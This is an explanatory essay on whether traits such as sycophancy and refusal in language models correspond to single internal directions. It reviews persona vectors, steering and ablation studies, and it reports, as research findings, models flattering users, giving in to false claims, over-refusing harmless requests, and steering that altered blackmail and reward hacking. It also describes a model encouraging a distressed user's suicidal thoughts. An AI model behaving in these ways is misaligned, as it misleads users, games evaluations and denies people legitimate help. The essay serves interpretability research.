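| What researchers do | Result with one shared factor | Result with a network |
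|---|---|---|
| Select models that happen to have the same essay score | The other two scores correlate at 0.33 | The other two scores correlate at 0.33 |
| Force every model to have the same essay score | The other two scores correlate at 0.49 | The other two scores correlate at 0.33 |
| Raise the essay score by one standard deviation | The other two scores do not change | The other two scores each rise by 0.49 |

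Under a shared factor, selecting models with equal essay scores gives a different result from forcing their scores to be equal. A naturally high essay score is a sign of high θ, so selecting models with equal scores also makes them more alike in θ, which weakens the correlation between the other two scores. A score that researchers impose is not evidence of θ, so the models still differ in θ as much as before. In the network, the essay score is one of the causes of the other two, so holding it constant by either method removes its influence.

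In the last row, raising the essay score in the network directly raises each of the other two scores by 0.33. Those two then raise each other until both have risen by 0.49. If researchers could raise θ by one standard deviation, the reflective model predicts that all three scores would rise by 0.7, but the network has nothing that corresponds to θ.

In practice, it is difficult to change one response and nothing else. Training a model to praise essays less might work by lowering θ. Flattery would then fall in every setting, and a researcher could mistake a shared cause for a network. Writing a flattering reply into the conversation avoids retraining, but the model then processes that reply as input, and this could strengthen a shared internal state for the rest of the conversation.

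Researchers can test a language model more directly than psychologists can test people, because they can hold constant an internal state that may be the shared cause while changing the earlier reply. If later flattery still increases, the tendencies must be linked in some way that doesn't depend on that state. If the increase disappears, the influence probably passes through the state, provided that holding it constant hasn't disrupted something else. The model would then have a shared cause that its own flattery strengthens, which is compatible with both the shared-cause view and the network view.

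## What finding a trait direction shows

Researchers have extracted directions for hundreds of traits from open language models, and they can often use such a direction both to detect a trait and to produce it on demand. Whether this shows that a single internal representation underlies the trait depends on how they made and tested the direction.

### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues developed the best-known method, which Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes for a general audience. A researcher supplies a trait's name and a description of it in ordinary language. An automated pipeline writes prompts that lead the model to show the trait and others that lead it to do the opposite, then records activations during the model's replies. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations for replies that show the trait and for replies that don't.

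The team tested two open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most experiments concerned evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). Others concerned politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

To test the vectors as a monitoring tool, the team wrote system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts) that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The reading along the persona vector rose before the model began its reply and predicted how far the reply would show the trait. Adding a vector also steered the model's behavior. The evil vector made it talk about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made it invent information.

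The most informative experiments involved fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. The team built datasets to give a model one or more of the bad traits. Some datasets did this indirectly. For example, training on wrong answers to maths problems made a model more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate. The team's forum summary, also titled *Persona vectors*, reports that changes in behaviour after fine-tuning correlated strongly with shifts along the matching vectors.

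Subtracting a vector from the trained model reversed the change in its behaviour, but also lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Adding the vector during training worked better. The model then had to change less to fit the bad examples, and it kept most of its good behaviour with little or no loss on MMLU.

The vectors could also predict a dataset's effect before any training. For each example, the team measured how much further along the vector the dataset's reply lay than the reply the model would have written itself. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with language models, training on the examples that scored highest for sycophancy produced the most sycophantic models, and training on the lowest-scoring ones produced the least. High-scoring examples still made models more sycophantic after a language model had filtered out the openly sycophantic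 ones. Some of the remaining high-scoring examples were surprising, such as requests for romantic role-play.

The pipeline extracts a vector from prompted flattery, and the same vector tracks flattery that a model learned in training and produces without being prompted. This is decent evidence, which the extraction step alone could not provide, that the two kinds of flattery have something in common inside the model. It is weaker evidence that each vector is specific to its trait, because a dataset that makes a model worse in three ways will move it along several vectors. If the sycophancy vector is specific to sycophancy, it should predict sycophancy better than the evil vector does.

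Chen and colleagues say they don't know why the vectors generalise so well. They suspect that a persona is a hidden factor that lasts for many tokens, so a model that has just shown a trait is likely to show it again soon. They also leave open whether traits with similar vectors tend to appear together, and whether methods based on directions miss some traits.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a similar method to map how the characters a model can play relate to one another. They studied three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and began with 275 roles, such as editor, jester, ghost and leviathan. They used five system prompts and 240 questions to generate 1,200 replies for each role. A second language model classified each reply as playing the role fully, partly or not at all.

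Lu and colleagues calculated separate directions for full and partial role-play, and kept a direction only if at least ten replies qualified for it. The 275 roles could have produced 550 directions, but only 377 to 463 met this threshold, depending on the model. The researchers then reran the pipeline with 240 traits in place of the roles.

A filter of this kind selects for traits that prompts can elicit, so it would keep a trait that the model shows only on request and drop one that it often shows but can't produce when asked. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, had a related problem with Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, which often didn't fully express a negative trait when they prompted it with the trait's name alone. They got more usable replies by also naming a character, for example by telling the model that it was Petyr Baelish from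 *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning. Even so, only 385 of their 414 traits passed the filters.

Lu and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the main dimensions along which the directions differ. For the roles, between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation. The first component was similar in all three models and ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles that resemble an AI assistant, such as reviewer and consultant. Later components varied more between models. The traits also had a distinctive first component, which ran from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter.

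The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the model's average activation when answering as itself, minus its average across all the roles it fully played. This axis was close to the first component for roles, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Steering away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities. Steering too far often made their responses mystical and theatrical.

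A direction for "calm" will partly be a direction for sounding like an assistant, so steering a model towards calm may also make it more methodical. A list of 240 traits, each with its own direction, is therefore not evidence that the model has 240 separate mechanisms.

### Directions for the Big Five

Many psychologists describe human personality using five broad traits, the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) extracted a direction for each trait by difference in means, using 5,000 texts high in the trait and 5,000 low in it. The cosine similarities between the directions showed considerable overlap.

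| | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.33 | 0.25 | −0.55 | 0.37 |
| Conscientiousness | | 0.04 | −0.41 | 0.33 |
| Extraversion | | | −0.46 | 0.68 |
| Neuroticism | | | | −0.48 |

Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so nearly all of these overlaps are far larger than chance would produce. The extraversion and openness directions have a cosine of 0.68, which means they are 47 degrees apart. If both have length one, adding one unit of extraversion to an activation also raises its openness score by 0.68.

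The neuroticism direction has a negative cosine with the other four trait directions, which all have positive cosines with one another. Neuroticism is also the only one of the five traits whose high end people usually regard as bad. The directions may therefore share a component that separates attractive personalities from unattractive ones, much as the first component in Lu and colleagues' trait analysis separated traits that suit an assistant from traits that don't. When Bhandari and colleagues made all five directions perpendicular, steering became much less effective, so whatever the directions share seems to contribute to steering's effect.

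They also report that three components captured 93 to 96% of the variation among the five directions in the four models they list. This is less impressive than it sounds, because three components would capture 75% even if the five directions were equally long and at right angles to one another. A standard analysis first subtracts the directions' average, which leaves only four dimensions to explain.

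Steering had large effects in most cases. A language model rated the replies from 1 to 5 for each trait. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the extraversion rating was 2.7 without steering, 4.5 with steering towards extraversion and 1.5 with steering away from it. The gap between steering towards a trait and steering away from it averaged 2.64 across the five traits, though it was only 1.2 for openness. The one clear failure in steering towards a trait was Qwen-14B's agreeableness rating, which fell slightly, from 3.9 to 3.7.

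By contrast, Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found little overlap between trait directions. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a fifty-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, which gave every character five trait scores and a set of self-descriptions. They then gave the model these descriptions, asked it unrelated questions, and recorded its activations. At each layer, they used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted each trait score. The five directions were nearly at right angles to one another.

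The two studies used different models and different texts, but the methods alone could account for much of the gap. With a difference in means, the direction for extraversion will partly reflect imagination if the extraverted texts are also more imaginative. Regression weights each number by how much it helps predict the score given the others, so it tends to discount what the traits have in common. The cosine between two trait directions therefore depends on both the model and the method, and is not a direct measure of how closely the traits are related inside the model.

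### A direction for every contrast

Subtracting one group's average activation from another's gives a direction even if the groups have nothing to do with a trait. Suppose activations have 4,096 entries that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. If a researcher divides 200 replies at random into two groups of 100, the difference between the averages will be about 9 units long. For a real trait that shifted activations by 3 units, the difference would be about 9.5 units long, so length hardly distinguishes the two. Testing on new replies can identify the random direction, because it will separate them no better than chance.

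Such a test doesn't help when the groups differ in some consistent but irrelevant way. Imagine a layer with only two numbers. The first determines how flattering the reply will be. The second records whether the text mentions flattery, and has no effect on the reply. The prompts that elicit flattery mention it, and the prompts that elicit plain replies don't, so the flattering replies average (3, 2) and the plain ones (1, 0). The difference is

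v = (3, 2) − (1, 0) = (2, 2)

The direction v weights both numbers equally, although only the first affects the model's behavior. Used as a probe, v gives the flattering average a score of 10 and the plain average a score of 2. Suppose a user pastes in an essay about flattery and the model replies plainly, with an activation of (1, 4). This activation also scores 10, so the probe wrongly classifies the reply as flattering.

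Steering wouldn't reveal the problem. Adding v to the plain average gives (3, 2), and the model flatters, but adding (2, 0) would have worked just as well and adding (0, 2) would have done nothing. Ablation wouldn't reveal it either, because removing everything along v turns both averages into (0.5, −0.5), and the difference in flattery disappears.

The solution is to mention flattery in the prompts for plain replies too, for instance by telling the model to avoid it. The average for those prompts then becomes (1, 2), and the difference becomes (2, 0). *Do LLMs “Feel”?* took a similar precaution with emotions by using only input texts without emotion words. This rules out emotion words in the input as an explanation of the difference, although whatever guides the model towards one emotion or another must still vary.

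An impure direction can also give a wrong answer about a model's ordinary character. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use directions to measure how strongly a model has a trait by default. They prompt it to show the trait, to avoid it, and to be neutral, and calculate how far the neutral average lies along the line between the other two:

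c = (n · v) / (v · v)

Here v runs from the trait-avoiding average to the trait-showing average, and n runs from the trait-avoiding average to the neutral average. A language model rates the trait-avoiding and trait-showing replies from 0 to 100, and the default score lies a fraction c of the way from the first rating to the second. This score changes less than questionnaire scores do when researchers reword the prompts.

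Suppose the neutral prompt in the two-number example mentions flattery without asking for it, and its average is (1, 2). Then n = (0, 2), and c = 4/8 = 0.5. If the extremes rate 10 and 90, the model's default score for flattery is 50. But the first number is the same as in the plain replies, so the model will behave like one that rates 10. The score could be wrong even if it were perfectly stable. Comparing it with ratings of the model's unprompted replies would show whether it was accurate.

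Even a pure direction may combine several mechanisms. Take Model B, which has separate mechanisms for flattery about essays, facts and politics, and suppose one number in its activations controls each. Flattering replies average (3, 0, 0) in the essay setting, (0, 3, 0) in the factual one and (0, 0, 3) in the political one, and plain replies average (0, 0, 0). A researcher who mixes the settings equally will get

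v = (1, 1, 1)

This direction gives every flattering reply a score of 3 and every plain reply a score of 0. Adding three times v to an activation switches on all three mechanisms, so steering produces flattery on any topic. By the usual standards, the researcher has found the model's sycophancy direction, even though the model has no single mechanism for sycophancy.

Two further tests would show the difference. The first is ablation, which turns (3, 0, 0) into (2, −1, −1), weakening the essay mechanism by only a third. The second is to extract a direction from one setting and test it in the others. The essay direction, (3, 0, 0), gives political flattery a score of 0, and steering with it has no effect on political flattery. Baez and colleagues made this kind of comparison for sycophancy about facts and opinions. It isn't possible with a pipeline that averages over many kinds of question,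 because averaging mixes the settings.

### The concept of a trait and the trait itself

Language models learn from text full of descriptions of people, so they need some way to represent what flatterers, cowards and extraverts are like. A direction that separates flattering replies from plain ones may reflect this knowledge. In that case, it would represent the concept of flattery, which a model can have without being prone to flatter.

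The study by Geng and colleagues shows how much of this knowledge a set of trait directions can contain. They used 77.4 million volunteer ratings of fictional characters to calculate how strongly each pair of traits goes together in people's judgements, and compared this with how similar the directions for the same traits are in Qwen. Across 73,920 pairs of traits, the two measures had a correlation of 0.77, which fell only to 0.71 when the researchers removed pairs of near-synonyms. The two main dimensions of the directions were intellectual competence and social warmth, which psychologists had found in human impressions of personality in the 1960s. Geng and colleagues point out that they only compared structures and did not test whether Qwen uses this structure for anything.

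They also had Qwen read dialogue by 256 characters who were not used to extract the trait directions. The readings along those directions partly matched people's ratings of the characters. The median correlation over all the traits was 0.33, and the correlation was positive for 95% of the characters. The directions came from replies Qwen wrote in character, yet they also responded to other people's lines while Qwen was only reading. A high cruelty reading for a villain's dialogue is therefore information about the villain, and it would be a mistake to attribute the cruelty to Qwen.

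An experiment by Lu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They fed role-playing replies from the finished version of Gemma to its base version, which had been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. The main dimensions of the two versions' activations were nearly identical. The base version hadn't written the replies, so its activations reflected how it processed characters in a text it was given. Gemma's assistant training can't have created those dimensions, though it may have moved the model to a particular position along them.

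Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, gave models the sixty statements of a standard Big Five questionnaire and asked which of the five traits each statement was about. This tests whether a model recognises the concept of extraversion, for example, which even a very introverted model could do perfectly. Probes could decode the right answer from the activations by about a fifth of the way through the network. Earlier studies of models acting out a personality had found the clearest signals in later layers. Harada and Hamada think the results differ because recognising a trait and expressing it are different tasks.

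They then looked for neurons (single units in the network) that responded more to statements about one trait than to statements about the others. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the sets of neurons for different traits overlapped less than chance would predict. To test what the neurons did, the researchers forced those for a target trait to very high values and those for the correct trait to very low ones. For some traits, this changed the probe's answer to the target trait more than 80% of the time. The model's own answers were harder to change. They matched the target trait about half the time at best, and in many cases switched to extraversion when the target was another trait.

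The intervention was very broad, covering the top 30% of neurons, and changing neurons in only one layer had almost no effect on the model's answers. So researchers can almost completely control a probe's output and still only partly control what the model writes, even when it only has to name a trait. The gap could well be wider for a trait expressed over a whole conversation, though Harada and Hamada did not test that.

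Trait concepts may be connected to a model's own behaviour. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Zare, the model has separate representations for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion. The directions for the current speaker overlap with those derived from stories about third parties. Yet steering with the emotion directions changed how often the model flattered users, resorted to blackmail, or engaged in reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is marked).

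Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) offers one explanation of how a concept could have such effects. It suggests that training pushes models to act like a character with human-like characteristics. A novelist uses what she knows about vanity to write a vain character's lines. If a model produces its replies in a similar way, its concept of flattery may be part of what makes its own replies flattering. The concept would still be distinct from the trait. The novelist has the same knowledge when she writes a modest character, but she doesn't apply it to that character. Likewise, a sycophantic model would be one that regularly applied its concept of flattery to its own part in the conversation.

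To test whether a direction represents the concept of flattery or the model's own tendency to flatter, researchers could measure it in situations where flattery is present but the model isn't flattering anyone. The model might summarise a fawning letter, explain what flattery is, or write a scene in which a courtier praises a king. A direction that gives high readings in all of these represents the concept, while one for the model's own tendency should give a high reading only when the model is about to flatter the user.

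Researchers could also compare a model before and after training that changes how much it flatters people. The model presumably represents the concept of flattery at both stages, but the typical reading along the trait direction in ordinary conversations should change with the behaviour. The fine-tuning results of Chen and colleagues resemble this test and are the best reason to think that persona vectors reflect more than concepts. The reading should be taken before the reply begins, because once a model has started to flatter someone, its own flattering words become part of its input and could activate the concept.

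### What steering leaves open

Steering shows that a certain change inside a model is enough to produce a behaviour, but not that the same change occurs when the model behaves that way without steering.

Steering a model away from a trait does not settle whether the subtracted direction produces that trait. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the sycophancy vector from a model that had become sycophantic through training, it flattered people less. That result is consistent with the vector having caused the flattery, but subtracting a large enough multiple of it could push a model towards bluntness even if the flattery came from somewhere else. The subtraction also reduced the model's general ability, which suggests that it affected more than the trait.

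Results from adding the vector during training are similarly ambiguous. The method may work because training would otherwise have moved the model along that vector. It may also work because the vector already makes the model flatter people, which leaves it little to learn from examples of flattery. In the second case, the method would prevent the trait even if ordinary training would have produced it through a different mechanism.

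Frising and Balcells found a direction that controlled a model's behaviour under one prompt but not under another. They gave the model ten statements, five extraverted and five introverted, and asked it to choose the five that fitted it best. Steering along the extraversion direction moved its choices from one end of the scale to the other. But when they added a description of an extraverted character to the prompt, the model chose extraverted statements at every strength of steering towards introversion, until its replies stopped making sense.

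This result is somewhat surprising because the researchers had extracted the direction from prompts with such descriptions. It suggests that the description influenced the model's choices by a route that the steering didn't affect. This could simply be because they steered only at the last token of the prompt, so the model could still use the description through attention. Steering seemed to have little effect on replies to open-ended questions even without a description, though the researchers judged this by reading the replies rather than scoring them.

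An experiment on the Assistant Axis comes closer to showing what happens in ordinary use. In a long conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the Assistant end of the axis without being steered, and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues then repeated the conversation with a limit that took effect only when the activation along the axis left its normal range. The harmful replies became milder or stopped, and in general this kind of limit did not reduce the models' abilities. Because the drift arose by itself and correcting it improved the behaviour, this is better evidence of an ordinary cause than steering provides. However, the axis measures how far a model has departed from its usual character, which covers many traits at once.

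The same approach would work for a single trait. Researchers could take conversations in which a model flatters users without any steering, and replace the part of each activation that lies along the trait direction with its average value in plain replies. If r is the direction rescaled to length one and p is that average value, the change is

h ← h + r (p − r · h)

Giving flattering replies the value typical of plain ones, unlike subtraction, can't push the model beyond the plain level. Suppose the model flatters the user in 80 of 100 conversations before this change and in only 20 after it. Then about 60 of the flattering replies depended on the direction or on something else the change disrupted, and the other 20 had another source. Equally large changes along random directions would show how much of the drop disruption alone could cause. The reverse experiment, giving plain replies the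 value typical of flattering ones, would show whether a natural amount of the state is enough to cause flattery. Steering often leaves this question open because researchers use much larger amounts.

A negative result would also need careful interpretation. If a model still flatters people after the change, the mechanism it disabled may have been producing the flattery before, and a second one may have taken over.

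### How each view reads a positive finding

On the pattern view, a trait direction is never part of what makes a model sycophantic. Chen and colleagues extracted an "evil" vector from two ordinary chat models, and nobody concluded that the models were evil. A steered model may well have the trait while the steering lasts, because its dispositions have changed. But that shows only that the unsteered model could acquire the trait, just as an iron nail can become a magnet without already being one. The fine-tuning results are more interesting on this view because they help predict how a model will behave in untested conversations, whether or not the vector is the mechanism behind that behavior.

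The direction matters more to an inner-state theorist, for whom it has to correspond to a state that causes the model's flattery in ordinary use. Steering alone can't establish that. The emotion representations in Claude are a promising case for those who also require the state to represent something. Zare is cautious even about these, because the interventions show only that the representations affect behaviour. Having an emotion would normally involve coordinated changes in attention, memory and readiness to act, and nobody has yet shown that these changes occur together.

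Model B also shows a weakness in using Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition to test for a single mechanism. With v = (1, 1, 1) and a threshold of 1.5, one simple rule identifies flattery in all three settings, although a different mechanism produces it in each. Uniform decoding is useful for monitoring a model, but it does not require a shared cause.

Those who think a trait needs a shared cause would therefore want evidence that a direction found in one setting also controls behaviour in the others, and that removing it eliminates the trait in all of them. They might also worry that different traits share the same cause. If extraversion and openness depend largely on the same underlying state, as the cosine of 0.68 could suggest, that state explains why the two appear together, but not why a model is extraverted rather than open. The more the directions for different traits are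 mixtures of a few common dimensions, the harder it is to match each trait word with its own cause.

On the network view, a trait is a set of tendencies that reinforce one another, and it would also yield a direction. Averaging activations over flattering replies would pick up all the tendencies at once, and steering would strengthen them all. A network and a single shared state could therefore produce the same persona vector, and researchers would have to alter the tendencies one at a time to tell them apart.

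## When one trait name covers several directions

A persona vector mixes every kind of flattery in its examples, so researchers have to sort the examples by kind, extract a direction from each group, and compare the results to learn whether each kind has its own direction. Two studies did this for sycophancy and for refusal, which people often take as a sign of caution, and found several directions for each.

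### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues studied two behaviours that people call sycophantic: agreeing with a user's false claim and praising the user. They compared both with genuine agreement, which is agreeing with a correct claim. If a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5, a model that can do the subtraction but answers "5" shows sycophantic agreement. If the user claims that it is 6, the answer "6" is genuine agreement. Telling the user "You are brilliant" counts as praise whether or not the claim is correct.

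Their nine datasets covered simple arithmetic and facts, such as which country a city is in. They varied the truth of the user's claim and the presence of praise independently, so that neither predicted the other. The simulated users introduced themselves as professors, because a five-year-old might deserve praise for an easy sum. To make it less likely that the praise direction would only track positive words, the researchers included phrases such as "perfectly adequate", which is not really praise, and "terribly effective", which is praise despite its negative word.

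Difference in means gave a direction at every layer for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the two agreement directions were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They began to diverge around layer 10, and their similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise direction had a similarity below 0.2 with both throughout. Four other models, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

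The researchers then steered three of the models. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 |
| | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 |
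| | Genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 |
| | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 |
| | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 |
| | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 |

Steering always changed the intended behaviour at least three times as much as any other. The separation was least clean in Llama, where steering praise also shifted one kind of agreement by almost 8 points. Steering didn't work this well at every layer. Depending on the model and behaviour, it had a noticeable and selective effect at between 11% and 63% of layers.

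The effects were much smaller on harder questions. On questions about popular misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with users' false claims 49.8% of the time, and strong steering along the sycophantic-agreement direction could only raise this to 52.7% or lower it to 45.3%. The steering was still selective, because genuine agreement barely changed. But most of the model's deference on these questions may come from something the direction doesn't capture. The test of praise was artificial, because the researchers had the model complete "you are" with an adjective and scored how flattering it was.

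These results are compatible with earlier work that successfully steered "sycophancy" as a whole, because a mixed direction can increase both behaviours, as in the example of Model B.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues described a single direction for refusal, and later studies found more than one. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues compared directions for eleven kinds of refusal, using requests from four benchmarks. Some requests called for refusal on safety or policy grounds, such as requests for help with crimes. Others asked for something the model couldn't do, treated it as a human being, or left out information it needed. One group came from a benchmark for over-refusal, the mistaken refusal of harmless requests.

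In Google's Gemma-2-9B, pairs of directions for different kinds of refusal typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions from separate samples of the same kind had average cosine similarities above 0.95, so sampling error can't explain the differences. The directions for safety and policy refusals tended to cluster separately from those for impossible or incomplete requests.

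Yet steering towards refusal along any of these directions led to much the same trade-off: as the model refused more of the requests it should refuse, it also refused more harmless ones. The similarity is uninformative at the highest steering strengths, where Gemma refused over 90% of both kinds of request, but it also appeared at lower strengths. When steering made Gemma refuse about two-thirds of harmless requests, it refused 98% of the requests it should refuse with the direction from hate speech, and 100% with the direction from requests that treated the model as human. The one clear exception among the three models tested was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen-7B-Chat, which left both refusal rates close to their starting value of 50%.

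The directions affected the models' refusals differently. When the researchers steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as human, it cited its own limitations, such as being only a text-based AI, in all its refusals in one test. With the direction for incomplete requests, it said the request was unclear in 76% of its refusals. With the direction for professional advice, it always gave safety or ethical reasons for refusing. These differences were less consistent in the other two models.

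Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for common parts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a long list, each feature with its own direction. For example, an activation might be three units of feature 12 plus one unit of feature 800. It is called "sparse" because only a small fraction of the features are active at once. Researchers can then check which features are active more often when a model refuses than when it answers a harmless request.

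All eleven kinds of refusal shared a core of features, while other features were specific to one or a few kinds. A combination of the top-ranked features closely matched each refusal direction, with average cosines of 0.85 to 0.97, so the directions appear to be different mixtures of partly shared features.

The size of the core is uncertain. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, ranked in the top 1,000 of 16,384 for all eleven kinds of refusal, but lists this long may include many features that barely distinguish refusals from ordinary answers. It is also unclear what some shared features represent. A language model that labelled the features from examples described one as "Malware and doxxing requests" in the data on crime and as "Translate/Transcribe Attached Media" in the data on unsupported requests.

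Joad and colleagues also found that the directions were not interchangeable when removed. Removing the direction for safety refusals left many refusals of other kinds in place. They concluded that the different kinds of refusal share a substantial component but don't reduce to one direction.

### Why distinct directions do not settle the matter

Two directions can be at right angles and still have the same effect, because the effect depends on what later layers do with the activations. Suppose one number in a model's activations rises when a request is dangerous, another rises when a request is incomplete, and the model refuses whenever their sum passes a threshold. The directions (2, 0) and (0, 2) are at right angles, but each raises the sum by 2. Steering along either one moves every request the same distance toward refusal, so both produce the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.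 This could explain Joad and colleagues' finding.

Similar directions can also have different effects. The cosine between (10, 1) and (10, −1) is 0.98, but if later layers use only the second number, steering along one does the opposite of steering along the other.

The cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between refusal directions are also hard to interpret. Nearly all the directions were computed against the same pool of harmless requests, so each runs from roughly the same starting point to the average for one kind of refusal. If the averages for two kinds were as far from each other as from the starting point, the three points would form an equilateral triangle, and the 60-degree angle between the directions would give a cosine of 0.5. The observed values could therefore arise even if the two kinds of request had nothing in common except differing from harmless ones.

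A similar problem affects the separation between sycophantic and genuine agreement. Suppose one number is 1 when a reply agrees with the user and −1 when it disagrees, and another is 1 when the reply is true and −1 when it is false. The averages for the four possible kinds of reply are then:

- genuine agreement: (1, 1)
- sycophantic agreement: (1, −1)
- correct disagreement: (−1, 1)
- incorrect disagreement: (−1, −1)

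Subtracting the average of the other three groups from each kind of agreement gives (4/3, 4/3) for genuine agreement and (4/3, −4/3) for sycophantic agreement. These directions are at right angles, although the first number represents agreement in both. If the early layers did not yet represent whether the reply was true, the second number would be 0 in every group, and the directions would be identical. Vennemeyer and colleagues observed this pattern.

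The example also explains how Vennemeyer and colleagues could steer sycophantic agreement without changing genuine agreement. The direction for sycophantic agreement pushes the model to agree and to say something false. Both pushes favour giving in when the user is wrong, but they cancel out when the user is right, because agreeing then means saying something true. One mechanism for agreement and another for truth could therefore produce all these results. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception, so their evidence doesn't rule out this explanation.

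The separation between praise and agreement is harder to explain away, but the two could still share a cause. A single tendency to please might lead a model both to praise users and to give in to them. Praising and agreeing require different words, so the model would still need different activations for each. Steering the activations for one behaviour would change that behaviour without changing the other. Similarly, when a single factor causes several test scores, artificially raising one score doesn't change the rest.

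The study's design would also hide such a shared cause. The researchers built the replies themselves and made praise independent of agreement, so their averages couldn't reveal a model's tendency to do both. Researchers would have to look for that tendency in conversations where the model chose its own replies.

### Whether the parts rise and fall together

A trait name that covers several directions can be interpreted in at least three ways. The name may cover two or more separate traits. It may describe one trait with several realizers, or mechanisms that each produce it, as in Model B. Or the trait may have a shared core with local variants, where one common cause combines with others that depend on the setting.

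The best way to decide whether a supposed trait is one trait or several is to see whether its parts rise and fall together. For example, researchers can check whether a new version of a model that gives in to users less often also praises them less, whether the models that overpraise essays most also give in most, and whether a change of topic or instructions affects both behaviours in the same way. They should then test whether a measurement of one part predicts the others in cases they haven't yet examined.

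| Interpretation | How the parts vary | What one part reveals about another |
|---|---|---|
| Separate traits | Mostly independently | Little |
| One trait with several realizers | Together, despite having different mechanisms | A lot, while whatever coordinates the mechanisms stays in place |
| Shared core with local variants | Partly together | The general level, but not the details |

The boundaries between these are gradual. If two parts have a correlation of 0.5, differences in one account for a quarter of the variation in the other. That is enough to help predict one from the other, but a developer who tested only one part could still be badly wrong about the other.

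This criterion fits the purpose of trait words, which is to predict behaviour in new cases. It also addresses the worry in Kim's jade argument, because it lets a category cover several mechanisms only if observations of one part support predictions about the rest. However, researchers need to examine more than one kind of variation, since a correlation across models may reflect only how companies trained them.

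A trait can't be defined only as a set of behaviours that rise and fall together, because that definition can group behaviours that people have good reason to distinguish. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared how often models changed an answer because of a user's claim with how often they did so because of a claim from a supposedly reliable source, such as a textbook. Half the claims were correct. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Instructions that made models defer less to users also made them defer less to reliable sources, and the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 in the four commercial models tested.

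Deferring to users and learning from good sources may both come from a general readiness to change an answer. That readiness could be the more basic trait, and sycophancy about facts would then be the cases where the model gives too much weight to a user's bare assertion. If so, a model might score low on sycophancy because it is stubborn rather than because it judges evidence well.

### Where the evidence points for sycophancy

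Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the two kinds of deference shared internal causes. In each of two open models, they disabled 1,000 of several billion weights, chosen using only examples of deference to users. On questions like those used to choose the weights, the rate of giving in to users fell from 57.4% to 37.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 51.3% to 29.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. Both models also became less responsive to reliable sources, even when the source would have corrected a mistake. When the researchers chose weights using only examples of reliable sources, about a third matched the original set. Repeating the original selection with different examples of deference to users gave an overlap of 70 to 85%, so the overlap between the two kinds of deference is substantial but far from complete.

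This intervention did not consistently reduce other kinds of sycophancy. The average score for overly positive feedback rose from 49.4% to 49.9% in Llama and from 42.2% to 47.9% in Qwen. These scores were noisy, since disabling random weights could shift the average by about five points. The models' excessive validation of users' feelings and choices did not clearly decrease either. Shapira and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may not be a single kind of failure.

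Instructions gave more mixed results. One instruction against sycophancy reduced how often Llama gave in from 57.4% to 21.8%, and how often it gave overly positive feedback from 49.4% to 25.3%. In Qwen, the same instruction reduced overly positive feedback from 42.2% to 29.1% but hardly changed how often the model gave in. Even in Llama, the drop in both behaviours is weak evidence of a shared cause, because a model can apply one instruction to several behaviours even if they normally have different causes.

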